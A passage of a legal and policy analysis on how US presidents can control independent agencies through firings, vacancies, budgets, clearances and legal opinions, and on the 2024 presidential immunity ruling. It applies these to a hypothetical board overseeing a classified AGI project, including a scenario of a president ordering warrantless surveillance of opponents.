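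Such comparisons cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation could explain both the independence and the low inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) studied more than 100 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found a significant effect in only a minority of them.

The formal law may also matter less than whether politicians respect it. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) measured central bank independence in 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent replacement of the bank's governor was a better predictor of high inflation.

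Thomas Drechsel (2024) studied contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016 instead of comparing countries. He used Nixon's campaign for lower interest rates to separate political pressure from ordinary meetings. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raised prices by roughly 7 to 8 percent over the following decade, without a lasting gain in output. The estimate depends on how well the Nixon episode identifies pressure at other times, but it is direct evidence about the United States. Together, the studies make a good case for protecting the Fed, but a much weaker case that a removal clause would work by itself.

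Presidents would face a similar temptation over AI releases, but the rest of the economic argument is harder to apply to AI. Surprise inflation stops helping once people expect it, so an independent central bank gives up little by refusing to create it. Releasing a powerful model early could bring military or commercial advantages even if everyone expected it. An independent AI board would have to weigh those advantages against the risks, and economists' models do not show how cautious it should be.

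Central bankers also have a clearer job than an AI board would. They can aim at a published inflation rate, and politicians usually push them in one direction, toward lower interest rates. An AI board would have no comparable measure of safety. Years without a disaster might mean that the board had done well, been lucky, or blocked harmless models. A president might press it to approve an ally's model one month and block a critic's the next, so appointing cautious members would not be enough to offset the pressure.

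Mistakes are also easier to correct in monetary policy than in AI oversight. The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year and can reverse a quarter-point change at its next meeting. If an AI board wrongly lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), the board cannot recall the copies.

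## How presidents control agencies without firing anyone

President Nixon could not legally fire Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, from its board for keeping interest rates too high, so he pressured Burns in other ways. In 1971 White House aides leaked a misleading story that Burns wanted a large pay raise while urging restraint on everyone else. Reporters also heard that Nixon might ask Congress to enlarge the board.

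Removal protection kept Burns in his job, but it could not prevent the job from becoming unpleasant. It also does not guarantee that the rest of the executive branch will provide an agency with new members, money, lawyers or, if the agency oversees secret work, access to secrets. A president who withholds any of these can change what an agency does while every member stays in office.

### Choosing the chair

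At most commissions the president can promote a sitting member to chair without a Senate vote. At the FTC this power comes from a 1950 reorganization plan, which also put the chair in charge of hiring staff, assigning work and spending the commission's money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows how much a chair can do alone. In 2008 the Energy Department applied to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. President Obama opposed the project and in 2009 made Gregory Jaczko, who also opposed it, the commission's chair. The next year Jaczko told the staff to wind down their safety review. The commission's inspector general later found that he had not been open with his colleagues about this, though he had acted within his budget authority.

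In August 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to resume work, because Congress had required a decision on the application and some money remained. By then Jaczko's order had stopped the safety review for almost three years.

### Empty seats and acting officials

A president can also weaken a board by not nominating anyone, since no court can order a nomination. In 2007 Congress rebuilt the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as an independent agency to oversee counterterrorism programs, many of them secret. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the board had no members until August 2012. The Senate did not confirm President Bush's nominees, and President Obama did not name a full slate until the end of 2011.

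During those four and a half years, the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014, after Edward Snowden exposed the program, a majority of the new board concluded that it had no adequate legal basis. Congress can reduce the problem by letting members stay until their successors arrive, as it does at the FTC, though that doesn't help if they resign.

When the head of a single-director agency leaves, the president can often name a temporary replacement at once. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 allows certain officials to serve without a new Senate vote, normally for 210 days and longer if a nomination is pending. When the CFPB's director resigned in November 2017, Trump put his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, in charge. The bureau's deputy director claimed the post and sued, but a trial judge refused to remove Mulvaney, who ran the bureau for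 just over a year. The CFPB director still had for-cause protection at the time, but it made no difference after the resignation.

The Act does not apply to members of multimember boards that run independent agencies, so a president can't fill an AI board with acting members. Courts also enforce the limits on temporary appointments to other offices. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the administration's method of installing chief federal prosecutors without Senate confirmation, according to Talking Points Memo's *Appeals Court Blocks Trump Scheme on US Attorneys* (2026).

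### Executive Order 14215

In February 2025, more than a year before *Slaughter*, Trump ordered independent agencies to accept much of the supervision that presidents already exercised over ordinary departments. His order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Executive Order 14215, Federal Register, 2025), rests on the unitary executive theory. It exempts the Fed's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

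The order requires each independent agency to have a White House liaison and to clear its strategic plan with the White House budget office, which also sets performance standards that the agency's leaders must meet. The order's two most important provisions concern agency rules and the interpretation of the law.

#### Review of rules

Since 1981, departments have had to send major draft rules, with an estimate of their costs and benefits, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the budget office. The office can send a rule back. In September 2011 it returned a draft that would have tightened the limit on ozone pollution, after Obama had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to withdraw it. The agency's head, Lisa Jackson, had wanted the stricter limit but complied and kept her job.

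Earlier presidents exempted independent agencies from this review. Susan Dudley, who ran the office under George W. Bush, explains in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* that the exemption rested partly on *Humphrey's Executor*. The reasoning was that presidents who could not fire commissioners over policy perhaps should not review the commissioners' policies either. *Slaughter* removed that reason. Dudley expects review to improve rules, because independent agencies have tended to analyze costs and benefits less thoroughly, but she worries that policy will swing more widely from one president to the next.

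White House review applies to general rules, not to decisions about a single company, so an AI licensing agency would have to submit its safety standards but not each license. Most rules on military or foreign affairs are also exempt.

In *The DIY Unitary Executive* (2021), Murphy suggested another limit. Even if the Constitution lets a president make an agency's decision personally, the president should have to do the work the statute requires of the agency, such as considering public comments and giving reasons that can survive in court. Murphy thinks presidents would seldom find this worth the trouble. But he acknowledges that they don't need to take over a decision if they can persuade the agency to change it, as Obama did with ozone.

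#### Binding interpretations of the law

The order also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch. Employees may not take a different position in rules, guidance or court without permission.

Suppose a statute let an AI board stop any training run that posed an "unreasonable risk." The attorney general could define the phrase so narrowly that no run would qualify. Judges would not have to accept that definition, but they would consider it only if someone sued, and few people would know enough about a secret program to sue.

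The Democratic Party challenged this part of the order in 2025 because of its possible effect on the Federal Election Commission. Judge Amir Ali dismissed the case that June because he found the prospect of a directive to the commission too speculative. An agency or a company might have a better case after a president had used the power.

### Control of money

Congress decides how much an agency may spend, but the White House budget office releases the money in installments, a process called apportionment. Under Executive Order 14215, the office must adjust independent agencies' installments to advance the president's priorities, and may forbid spending on particular activities where the law permits. The office might, for example, release money for an AI board's annual report but not for the computers it needs to test models.

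The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and can usually hold the money for only 45 days of congressional session while waiting for an answer. Enforcing the Act takes time. In the summer of 2019, the budget office used footnotes in apportionment documents to hold back about $214 million in military aid for Ukraine. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that this broke the law, but not until January 2020, four months after the White House released the aid.

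It is also unclear who can sue. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid that was about to expire, saying that the 1974 Act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. In August 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stopped the administration from freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*. That month the same court threw out an order blocking a much wider funding freeze. Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that the budget office had withdrawn the memo behind the freeze, so the court had nothing left to decide.

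Separate funding helps an agency only if its leader asks for the money. The CFPB can draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, but Mulvaney asked for nothing in his first quarterly request. Russell Vought, another budget director whom Trump made acting head of the bureau, did the same in February 2025.

### Control of lawsuits

By statute, Justice Department lawyers represent federal agencies in court unless Congress provides otherwise. Many independent agencies use their own lawyers in the lower courts but still need the department for a Supreme Court case. In 1993 the Federal Election Commission lost a case over whether its membership was constitutional and asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The justices dismissed the request in 1994 because the commission had no authority to file it on its own, and the solicitor general, the department's top courtroom lawyer, had approved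 it only after the deadline.

Congress can give an agency full authority to represent itself in court, though Executive Order 14215 would still restrict the legal positions its lawyers could take. If the Defense Department refused to give an AI board test results, the board might have to take its complaint to the president, because judges are often reluctant to hear lawsuits between two parts of the executive branch.

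### Security clearances

In early 2006 the Justice Department's ethics office began investigating whether department lawyers had acted properly in approving an NSA program that wiretapped people without warrants. The investigators needed clearances for the program, and Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later told the Senate that President Bush had refused to grant them. The office closed its inquiry within months, and no one was fired. The investigators received clearances in November 2007, after a new attorney general took office.

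To see classified information, an official needs a clearance (an agency's judgment that the person is trustworthy), a signed secrecy agreement, and a "need to know," meaning that the official's work requires that particular information. The most sensitive programs also have their own access lists. A president could revoke a board member's clearance, or leave it in place and remove the member from a program's access list.

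#### *Egan* and the right to go to court

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him because the job required one. The law allowed him to appeal his dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had to decide whether it could also examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

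In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures in denying Thomas Egan a security clearance, but not whether it had judged him correctly. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority over classified information comes from the Constitution, and that deciding whom to trust is a prediction that outsiders are poorly placed to judge. Egan's legal protection from dismissal therefore did him little good. A president might do the same to a protected board member by revoking the member's clearance and then citing the inability to do the job as cause for removal.

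*Egan* left open two routes to judicial review. Blackmun said courts hesitate to interfere in national security unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise," which suggests that Congress can provide for review. The case also did not involve a claim that the Navy had violated Egan's constitutional rights. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims.

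#### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Trump told every agency to revoke the security clearances of several people and "immediately rescind" their access to classified information. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), they included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and who sued over the order.

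Judge Ali ruled for Zaid that December. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali agreed that courts cannot second-guess a judgment about national security risk, but held that they can review how the government revoked a clearance. He found that Trump had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Zaid for representing people opposed to the government. The government had also publicly accused Zaid of disloyalty and damaged his career without letting him respond, which probably violated due process.

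The ruling protected only Zaid, not the 14 others on the list, according to Associated Press' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025). It also left agencies free to revoke his clearance through their normal procedures. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reported that the government appealed and said it would obey the ruling in the meantime, but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke the clearance again for new reasons.

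Four law firms also won trial court rulings against orders that, among other penalties, took away their lawyers' security clearances. In one case, Judge John Bates held that Trump could not use Jenner & Block's clients as a reason to strip its clearances, according to Axios' *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (2025).

The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal in the law firm cases on May 14, 2026. The Justice Department's lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, whatever the reason. Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* that this argument covered revocations based on the holder's race or religion, or on a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026),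 two of the three judges pressed the department on how far the power would go, and the third, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent let the court decide the clearance dispute.

The Seventh Circuit had taken a middle position three weeks earlier, in a case about a former Homeland Security employee who said the department had stalled his clearance in retaliation for discrimination complaints. He lost because of *Egan*, but the court called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit," Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported. This means *Egan* restricts what a court may decide about a clearance, but not its power to hear the case.

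In August, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he would sue to get his security clearance back (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026).

#### Why a board member would have a weaker case

Zaid won, but he was a private lawyer whom the president had attacked in public. A member of an AI board would find it harder to use either of Zaid's main arguments. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and a member's objections to a model would probably fall under that rule. If the White House gave no reason and made no announcement, the member would also have trouble showing damage to their reputation.

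Congress could help by writing a right of access into the board's statute. ACLU of D.C. (2026) argues in its brief supporting Zaid that Congress has already legislated on clearances, so the president's power over them is not absolute. A president might still claim a constitutional right to withhold the information. The board would then have to go to court, and even a quick win could come after the project had made its decision.

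### The threat of removal

A president who can fire officials rarely has to. Kagan wrote in 2001, in a passage Murphy quotes, that officials may give in to a president because they feel loyal to him, want his help with budgets or appointments, or, in extreme cases, "respect and fear his removal power."

In a simple model of the fear of being fired, a board member values voting their conscience at *v*, values keeping the job at *J*, and thinks that defying the president carries a probability *q* of being fired. The member will defy the president only if *v* is greater than *qJ*. Removal protection lowered *q*, and *Slaughter* raised it for most agencies. If *q* is high enough, every member gives in and the president fires no one, so a low number of firings is poor evidence that a board is independent. Members who are rich or close to retirement have a lower *J*, so they will tend to defy the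 president even at a higher *q*.

#### What studies found before 2025

Political scientists have usually tested independence by checking whether an agency's decisions change with the president. Terry Moe (1982) found that decisions did change at the FTC, the SEC and the National Labor Relations Board. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven agencies, including independent commissions, in the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political control. New appointments had the most influence, more than budgets or legislation.

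Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz (2013) found no feature common to every agency that people call independent, not even removal protection. Jennifer Selin (2015) scored 321 federal agencies on 50 features and concluded that independence has two dimensions that can vary separately: limits on whom a president can appoint, and limits on political review of an agency's policies.

Strong legal protection may encourage presidents and prime ministers to choose loyalists. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied about 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 Western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get jobs at agencies with more legal independence, presumably because governments expected to have less control over those agencies later.

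Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel (2018) found better results for party caps. They estimated the politics of appointees to 23 US agencies from campaign donations, and found that in recent decades presidents had usually filled the other party's seats with people who shared that party's views.

These studies suggest that protection from removal predicted independence poorly unless an agency also had some control over its members, money and policies. They do not show that the protection was useless. Congress gave it to agencies it already wanted to be independent, so its effect is hard to isolate. Yearly counts of decisions would also miss a board's refusal to do what a president wanted in a particular case.

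### How fast each method would work on a secret AI program

The table ranks these methods for a multimember board that oversees a classified AI program. The times are rough estimates based on the cases above.

| Method | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off access to secrets | Hours | Courts may hear constitutional claims, but slowly. |
| Threatening removal | Hours to days | Some members will accept being fired. |
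| Replacing the chair | Days | Other members keep their votes. |
| Issuing a binding legal opinion | Days to weeks | A court can reject it if someone sues. |
| Holding back money | Weeks to months | The board can spend what it already has. |
| Refusing to go to court | Weeks to months | It matters only if the board needs a judge. |
| Reviewing draft rules | Months | It does not cover single decisions or most military rules. |
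| Choosing new members or leaving seats empty | Months to years | A seat must first become vacant. |

If one administrator ran the oversight body and resigned, the president could install an acting replacement the same day.

Cutting off access would also be the hardest method for outsiders to notice. The members would keep their titles and votes, and the details they needed for a public complaint might be classified. When they voted on whether to deploy a model, they would know only what its developers had chosen to tell them.

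## The 2024 immunity ruling and unlawful orders

A president who controlled an AGI project could use it to commit crimes, such as spying on political opponents. Whether anyone could later prosecute the president would depend on the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. United States* (2024).

In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Donald Trump, then out of office, on four counts for his efforts to overturn the 2020 election. No former president had ever faced prosecution for acts in office. Trump claimed immunity for everything within the "outer perimeter" of his official duties, the same protection presidents have had against damages suits since 1982. Two lower courts held that former presidents have no immunity from criminal charges, but on July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they have some.

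Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a president who feared prison after leaving office might avoid decisions that the public interest required. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that earlier presidents had believed they could face charges and had governed boldly anyway. She noted that President Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon made sense only if Nixon could have faced charges for abusing his office.

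### Three levels of immunity

The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Immunity from Criminal Prosecution in Trump v. United States* (2024) describes the result as a three-tiered framework:

- **Core powers.** A president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone. Congress cannot make their use a crime, and courts cannot examine it.
- **Other official acts.** A president has at least presumptive immunity. To overcome it, prosecutors must show that bringing the charge carries no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority or work.
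- **Unofficial acts.** A president has no immunity.

Roberts left open whether immunity for official acts outside the president's core powers should also be absolute. Sotomayor thought the question hardly mattered, because she could not easily imagine a prosecution that posed no danger of intrusion on the executive branch. Justice Barrett, who joined most of Roberts's opinion, would have rejected absolute immunity for these acts. She thought Congress can sometimes make official conduct a crime, and she saw no obstacle to charging Trump for asking the speaker of the Arizona House to call a hearing on election fraud, since presidents have no authority over state legislatures. Four justices, Barrett and the three dissenters, would therefore have allowed some prosecutions for official acts.

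Official acts include anything "not manifestly or palpably beyond" a president's authority, and a judge may not call an act unofficial just because it broke a law that applies to everyone. Roberts held that Trump was presumptively immune for pressing Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes, though prosecutors could try to overcome the presumption because presidents have no role in counting those votes. He sent the allegations about false slates of electors and Trump's speech on January 6 back to the trial judge.

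Just Security's *The Supreme Court's "Presumptive Immunity" Standard* objects to dividing the case this way. The indictment described the pressure on Pence as a method of committing the alleged crimes, not as a separate crime. By testing each method separately, the Court could find immunity for part of a plan without asking whether the whole plan was official.

### Firing and prosecution as core powers

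Roberts's leading example of a core power was the pardon. In 1870 Congress passed a law to stop former rebels from using a presidential pardon as evidence when they tried to reclaim their property. The Court struck the law down because Congress cannot change what a pardon does. Roberts put the removal power in the same category, relying on *Myers* and *Seila Law*.

Roberts applied this to Trump's dealings with the Justice Department. According to the indictment, Trump wanted the department to open sham investigations of election fraud and send several states a letter about its supposed findings. When the acting attorney general resisted, Trump repeatedly threatened to replace him. Roberts held that Trump was absolutely immune for all of this alleged conduct. He wrote that presidents have exclusive authority over whom the federal government investigates and prosecutes, and that they keep it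 even if the investigations are shams.

Sotomayor pointed out that prosecutors had not charged Trump with firing anyone or threatening to. She warned that under Roberts's reasoning a president might be immune even for fabricating evidence and insisting that the Justice Department use it in a criminal case. Barrett agreed that supervising and removing senior department officials is a core power, but she did not read the opinion as treating everything a president does to enforce the law as a core power.

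In 2024 it was unclear how many firings the immunity ruling covered, because *Humphrey's Executor* still let Congress protect some commissioners. Slaughter's lawyers later used the idea of core powers to suggest that Congress could protect the members of any agency that did not wield them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected her case in June 2026. Roberts wrote that the removal power is "as much outside Congress's control" as the powers to pardon, veto bills and recognize foreign governments. On that view, removal is itself a core power, whatever work the fired official does.

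Together, the two rulings let a president fire the head of almost any agency that regulates AI without risking prosecution for the firing.

### Motive and evidence

Criminal cases usually depend on what the defendant knew and intended. Roberts limited both kinds of proof against a former president.

Judges may not consider the president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. Roberts took this rule from the 1982 damages case, in which an Air Force employee said Nixon had approved a reorganization to get rid of him. The Air Force said the aim was efficiency. The Court declined to decide which was true because an inquiry into motive would be too intrusive. Under the same rule, an order to investigate a rival's foreign contacts is just as official if the president's only aim is revenge.

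Prosecutors also may not use testimony or private records from a president or the president's advisers to examine an immune act, even when they charge only unofficial conduct. The government had wanted to use official conversations to prove that Trump knew his fraud claims were false. Roberts thought such evidence would let a jury indirectly punish a president for immune acts.

Barrett refused to join this part of the opinion, so it had only five votes. Using the example of a president who takes a bribe, she argued that the jury must hear about both the payment and the official favor, and that judges can already exclude evidence that would unfairly prejudice a jury. Roberts answered in a footnote that prosecutors could use the public record to show that the president granted the favor, and could prove what the president demanded or received in return. They could not use advisers' testimony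 to show how the president reached the decision. Prosecutors can therefore still bring bribery cases, but the cases are much harder to prove because the evidence linking the payment to the favor is often in private conversations.

### The dissenters' hypotheticals

Sotomayor thought a president would now be immune from prosecution for ordering the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a political rival, organizing a military coup to stay in power, or taking a bribe for a pardon. Justice Jackson wrote more cautiously that a president who admitted ordering the murder of rivals would have "a fair shot at getting immunity." She also asked whether a president entitled to remove the attorney general could do it by poisoning him.

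Roberts accused the dissenters of "fear mongering on the basis of extreme hypotheticals." He wrote that the Court had decided only that discussions with the Justice Department were immune and had left most of the rest to the trial judge. He thought a more likely danger was that each president would prosecute the last one. Almost every president fails to enforce some law fully, and a hostile prosecutor could call that a conspiracy to defraud the United States.

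Roberts did not say, however, that a prosecutor could charge any of the presidents in the dissenters' examples. The bribery example is overstated, given his footnote. The assassination example is harder to dismiss. Roberts listed command of the armed forces among a president's duties but did not say whether it is a core power. If it is not, a court could decide that prosecuting the murder of a rival would not interfere with any legitimate presidential function. Neither a president planning such a crime nor a prosecutor could be sure whether the case would go to trial.

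### The ruling in the lower courts

The election case ended before any judge could apply the new test to it. In August 2024, prosecutors obtained a revised indictment that omitted the Justice Department allegations, and they dropped the case after Trump won the November election. The Justice Department has long held that no one can prosecute a sitting president. Eddington (2026) notes in *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power* that the department's 2000 opinion to that effect came from a Democratic administration.

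The evidence rule has had more effect in New York, where a state jury convicted Trump in May 2024 of falsifying business records to hide a payment to the adult film actress Stormy Daniels. The payment was private, but Trump argues that prosecutors relied on evidence of official acts, including testimony from White House aides. A federal judge ruled against him more than once, according to CBS News' *Judge again rejects Trump's bid to erase his New York hush money conviction*. On November 23, 2026, an appeals court moved the case to federal court, where he could seek dismissal on immunity grounds (Sisak, *Appeals court gives Trump path to erase hush money conviction*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as a new chance to get the case moved.

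In civil suits over the January 6 attack, Trump has argued that the 2024 decision changed an earlier D.C. Circuit test, under which a president running for reelection has no immunity for what he does as a candidate. Judge Amit Mehta addressed that argument in a March *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). He also rejected the Justice Department's certification that Trump had acted within the scope of his job, which would have made the government the defendant in his place.

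Dwyer (2026), in *After sweeping SCOTUS presidential immunity ruling, Trump wields it broadly*, reports that the administration has used the decision outside court in a broader push for power. *The Fate, to Date, of Trump v. United States*, a legal commentary, predicted that government lawyers would rely more on Roberts's statements about removal and prosecution than on the immunity itself. Almost two years after the decision, it found the publicly measurable impact smaller than expected. Neither finding shows how much the ruling has changed what presidents are willing to order in private.

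### The duty to refuse

The Court gave immunity only to presidents, not their subordinates. Chief Justice Roberts justified it by the president's position as "the only person who alone composes a branch of government," which no subordinate holds.

An order does not make an illegal act legal. In 1799 Captain George Little of the US Navy seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port, as his instructions allowed. The statute those instructions were based on authorized seizing only ships sailing to French ports. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages despite his instructions. Modern military law protects service members who obey an illegal order, unless they knew it was illegal or any person of ordinary sense would have known.

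Civilians can raise similar defenses, arguing that they had public authority for their actions or reasonably relied on an official who seemed to have it. In 1971, after Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a White House team broke into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated him. Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman went to prison for conspiring to violate the psychiatrist's rights. An appeals court upheld his conviction but overturned those of two burglars, who said they had trusted a White House operative's apparent authority. Senior officials who know the whole plan therefore face more legal risk than junior staff who know only their own part.

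Officials can refuse an illegal order, but the law does not always protect their jobs when they do. Since 1989, a federal statute has barred agencies from punishing many civil servants for refusing to break the law. The statute does not cover political appointees in policymaking jobs or employees of the main intelligence agencies. The head of an AGI project would therefore probably have no protection, and neither would the staff if an intelligence agency ran the project.

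### An order to use AGI against political opponents

Suppose a president orders the head of a civilian AGI project to search opposition politicians' private messages for damaging material. The head refuses, so the president fires the head and appoints a successor, who has the staff carry out the search. Without a warrant or other legal authority, the search would be illegal surveillance, and those who planned it could also be charged with conspiring against the victims' constitutional rights. The table shows who could face federal prosecution.

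| Step | President | Official | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president gives the order | Probably not, unless a court finds the order unofficial | No, because the head refuses | No |
| The president fires the head | No | No | No |
| The president appoints a successor | Almost certainly not | Only if the successor has already agreed to the plan | No |
| The successor runs the search | Only if the order was unofficial or prosecutors overcome the presumption | Yes | Yes, if they know enough about the plan |
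| The president pardons those involved | No, though taking a bribe for a pardon could be a crime | No longer, for the crimes the pardon covers | No longer, for the crimes the pardon covers |

#### The order and the firing

The president's immunity would depend partly on which part of the government ran the project. If the Justice Department ran it and the president called the search a criminal investigation, the order would closely resemble the conversations that Roberts held absolutely immune. If the Energy Department ran it, the president would probably have only presumptive immunity. If the military ran it, the president's immunity would depend on how much of a president's military command the courts treat as a core power.

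The wording of the order would matter too. An instruction to look for foreign influence sounds official, and a court could not ask whether that was the president's real motive. A court could more easily call the order unofficial if it said to send the politicians' messages to the president's reelection campaign.

Prosecutors might charge only the delivery of stolen messages to the campaign. If the order to search for the messages was immune, the fired head could not testify about that order at the president's trial. That would exclude the best witness's account of what the president knew, including any warning from the head that the search was illegal.

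The president could fire the agency head without criminal risk, even if he openly gave the refusal as the reason. Appointing the successor would be almost as safe. The government told the Court in 2024 that Congress cannot regulate the president's power to make appointments.

#### The successor and the staff

The successor would have no presidential immunity and would know why the last head had lost the job. A written opinion from the attorney general that the search was legal would help the successor's defense, especially if the successor could show that they had honestly relied on it. Inside the Justice Department, the successor might also argue that Congress cannot punish an official for carrying out a president's core decision. Roberts did not address that argument.

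Engineers who chose the targets or read the messages would be at risk, but not someone who kept the servers running without knowing about the search. Dividing up the work would therefore reduce the staff's legal exposure, but it would also leave fewer people who knew enough to refuse, and perhaps none if the AI system could do the work without them.

Federal charges would be unlikely while the same president controlled the Justice Department. In 1973 Senator Sam Ervin proposed making the department independent, under an attorney general with a six-year term and removal protection. According to Eddington, Attorney General William Saxbe testified that this would take a constitutional amendment. *Slaughter* makes Saxbe's view much harder to dispute. A later administration could bring charges, but the usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, and if the president gave the order early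 in a term, most of that time could pass before a new administration took office.

#### What a pardon would change

A president can pardon people before anyone charges them, though not before they commit the crime. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger less than two weeks before his trial over the Iran-Contra affair. In the AGI case, the president could pardon the successor and every engineer on the day the search ended, and could promise them this beforehand. The successor and engineers could not enforce that promise, but it might persuade someone who was hesitating.

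A pardon covers only federal crimes, including those under the local laws of Washington, D.C. A state could still prosecute if the search broke its computer-crime laws. The defendants could ask to move the case to federal court and claim immunity there. They would be immune if federal law had authorized their conduct and they had done no more than necessary. Victims could still sue for damages, though other legal defenses might defeat their suits. The pardoned staff would lose much of their right to refuse to testify, so Congress could learn more from them after a pardon than before.

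Whether presidents can pardon themselves is unsettled. The Justice Department said in 1974 that they cannot. Representative Jamie Raskin's Protecting Our Democracy Act, reintroduced in May 2026, would ban self-pardons, but Eddington doubts that ordinary statutes can restrain a president who is willing to ignore them. In April the Justice Department declared that the law requiring presidents to preserve their records is unconstitutional and said the president need not comply with it. If the White House destroyed its records of the order, investigators would depend even more on witnesses.

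Subordinates' fear of prison is a weaker check than it first appears. The president has a good chance of immunity and can remove the risk of federal prison for everyone else.

### Court orders and impeachment

Immunity from prosecution does not make an order lawful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, and the government gave them back. Roberts cited that case in both the immunity ruling and *Slaughter* as an example of the limits on presidents. Politicians who learned of the AGI search could likewise ask a judge to stop the officials running it.

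The targets of an AI search would have to learn of it before they could challenge it in court. In 2013 the Court threw out a challenge to a secret surveillance program because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. An AI search that left no trace on its targets' devices would present the same problem. A fired project head might be the only person willing and able to alert the targets, and secrecy laws could make doing so risky.

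Impeachment also remains available. In 2024, Trump argued that prosecutors could charge a former president only after the Senate had convicted him. The Court rejected this argument, partly because a president who hid a crime until leaving office could never face charges for it. Congress can also impeach an official such as the successor, and a pardon would not protect that official from removal or a ban on future office.

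The Senate has never reached the two-thirds vote needed to convict a president. A conviction would end the president's control of the project, but Sotomayor noted that under Roberts's ruling, even a president convicted by the Senate would keep immunity from prosecution for official acts.

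## Agency firings and presidential control of AI oversight, 2025 to 2026

President Trump fired, or tried to fire, 20 officials with for-cause protection in little more than a year after returning to office, including Rebecca Slaughter and Lisa Cook. *Dismantling Independence*, Piper's count for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, found that they came from 12 of the 17 full-time boards and commissions whose members had that protection. The count ends before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, so Trump made all of these attempts while *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law.

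Of the 33 full-time boards, 23 have a rule on party balance, usually a cap on one party's seats. By the time of Piper's count, nine of those 23 had no member from the opposing party. The Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats. By custom, earlier presidents had usually nominated members of the other party too, and the Senate had often confirmed nominees in bipartisan pairs.

Several boards lost so many members that they could not act, or could act only through one person.

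| Body | Members Trump fired | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board | One Democrat, January 2025 | No quorum for several months |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | One Democrat, February 2025 | No quorum for several months |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Two Democrats, January 2025 | No quorum until October 2025 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Three Democrats, January 2025 | One member left and no quorum |
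| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Three Democrats, May 2025 | One commissioner left, who decides alone |
| Election Assistance Commission | Its members, July 2026 | Too few members for the three votes it needs to act |

The only clear firings after *Slaughter* were at the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections. *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (Turley, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed its members for failing to implement voter identification and security measures. But the commission's statute never mentioned removal, so even these firings may not have depended on the ruling.

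The effects of losing a quorum vary by agency. Federal employees had nowhere to appeal while the Merit Systems Protection Board could not decide cases, at a time when the administration was cutting the workforce. The Consumer Product Safety Commission kept issuing standards and settling with companies under its one remaining member. For an AI licensing board, the effect would depend on its statute. A president could halt releases by emptying the board if developers needed its approval first, but doing so would allow every release if developers could go ahead unless the board objected.

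### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

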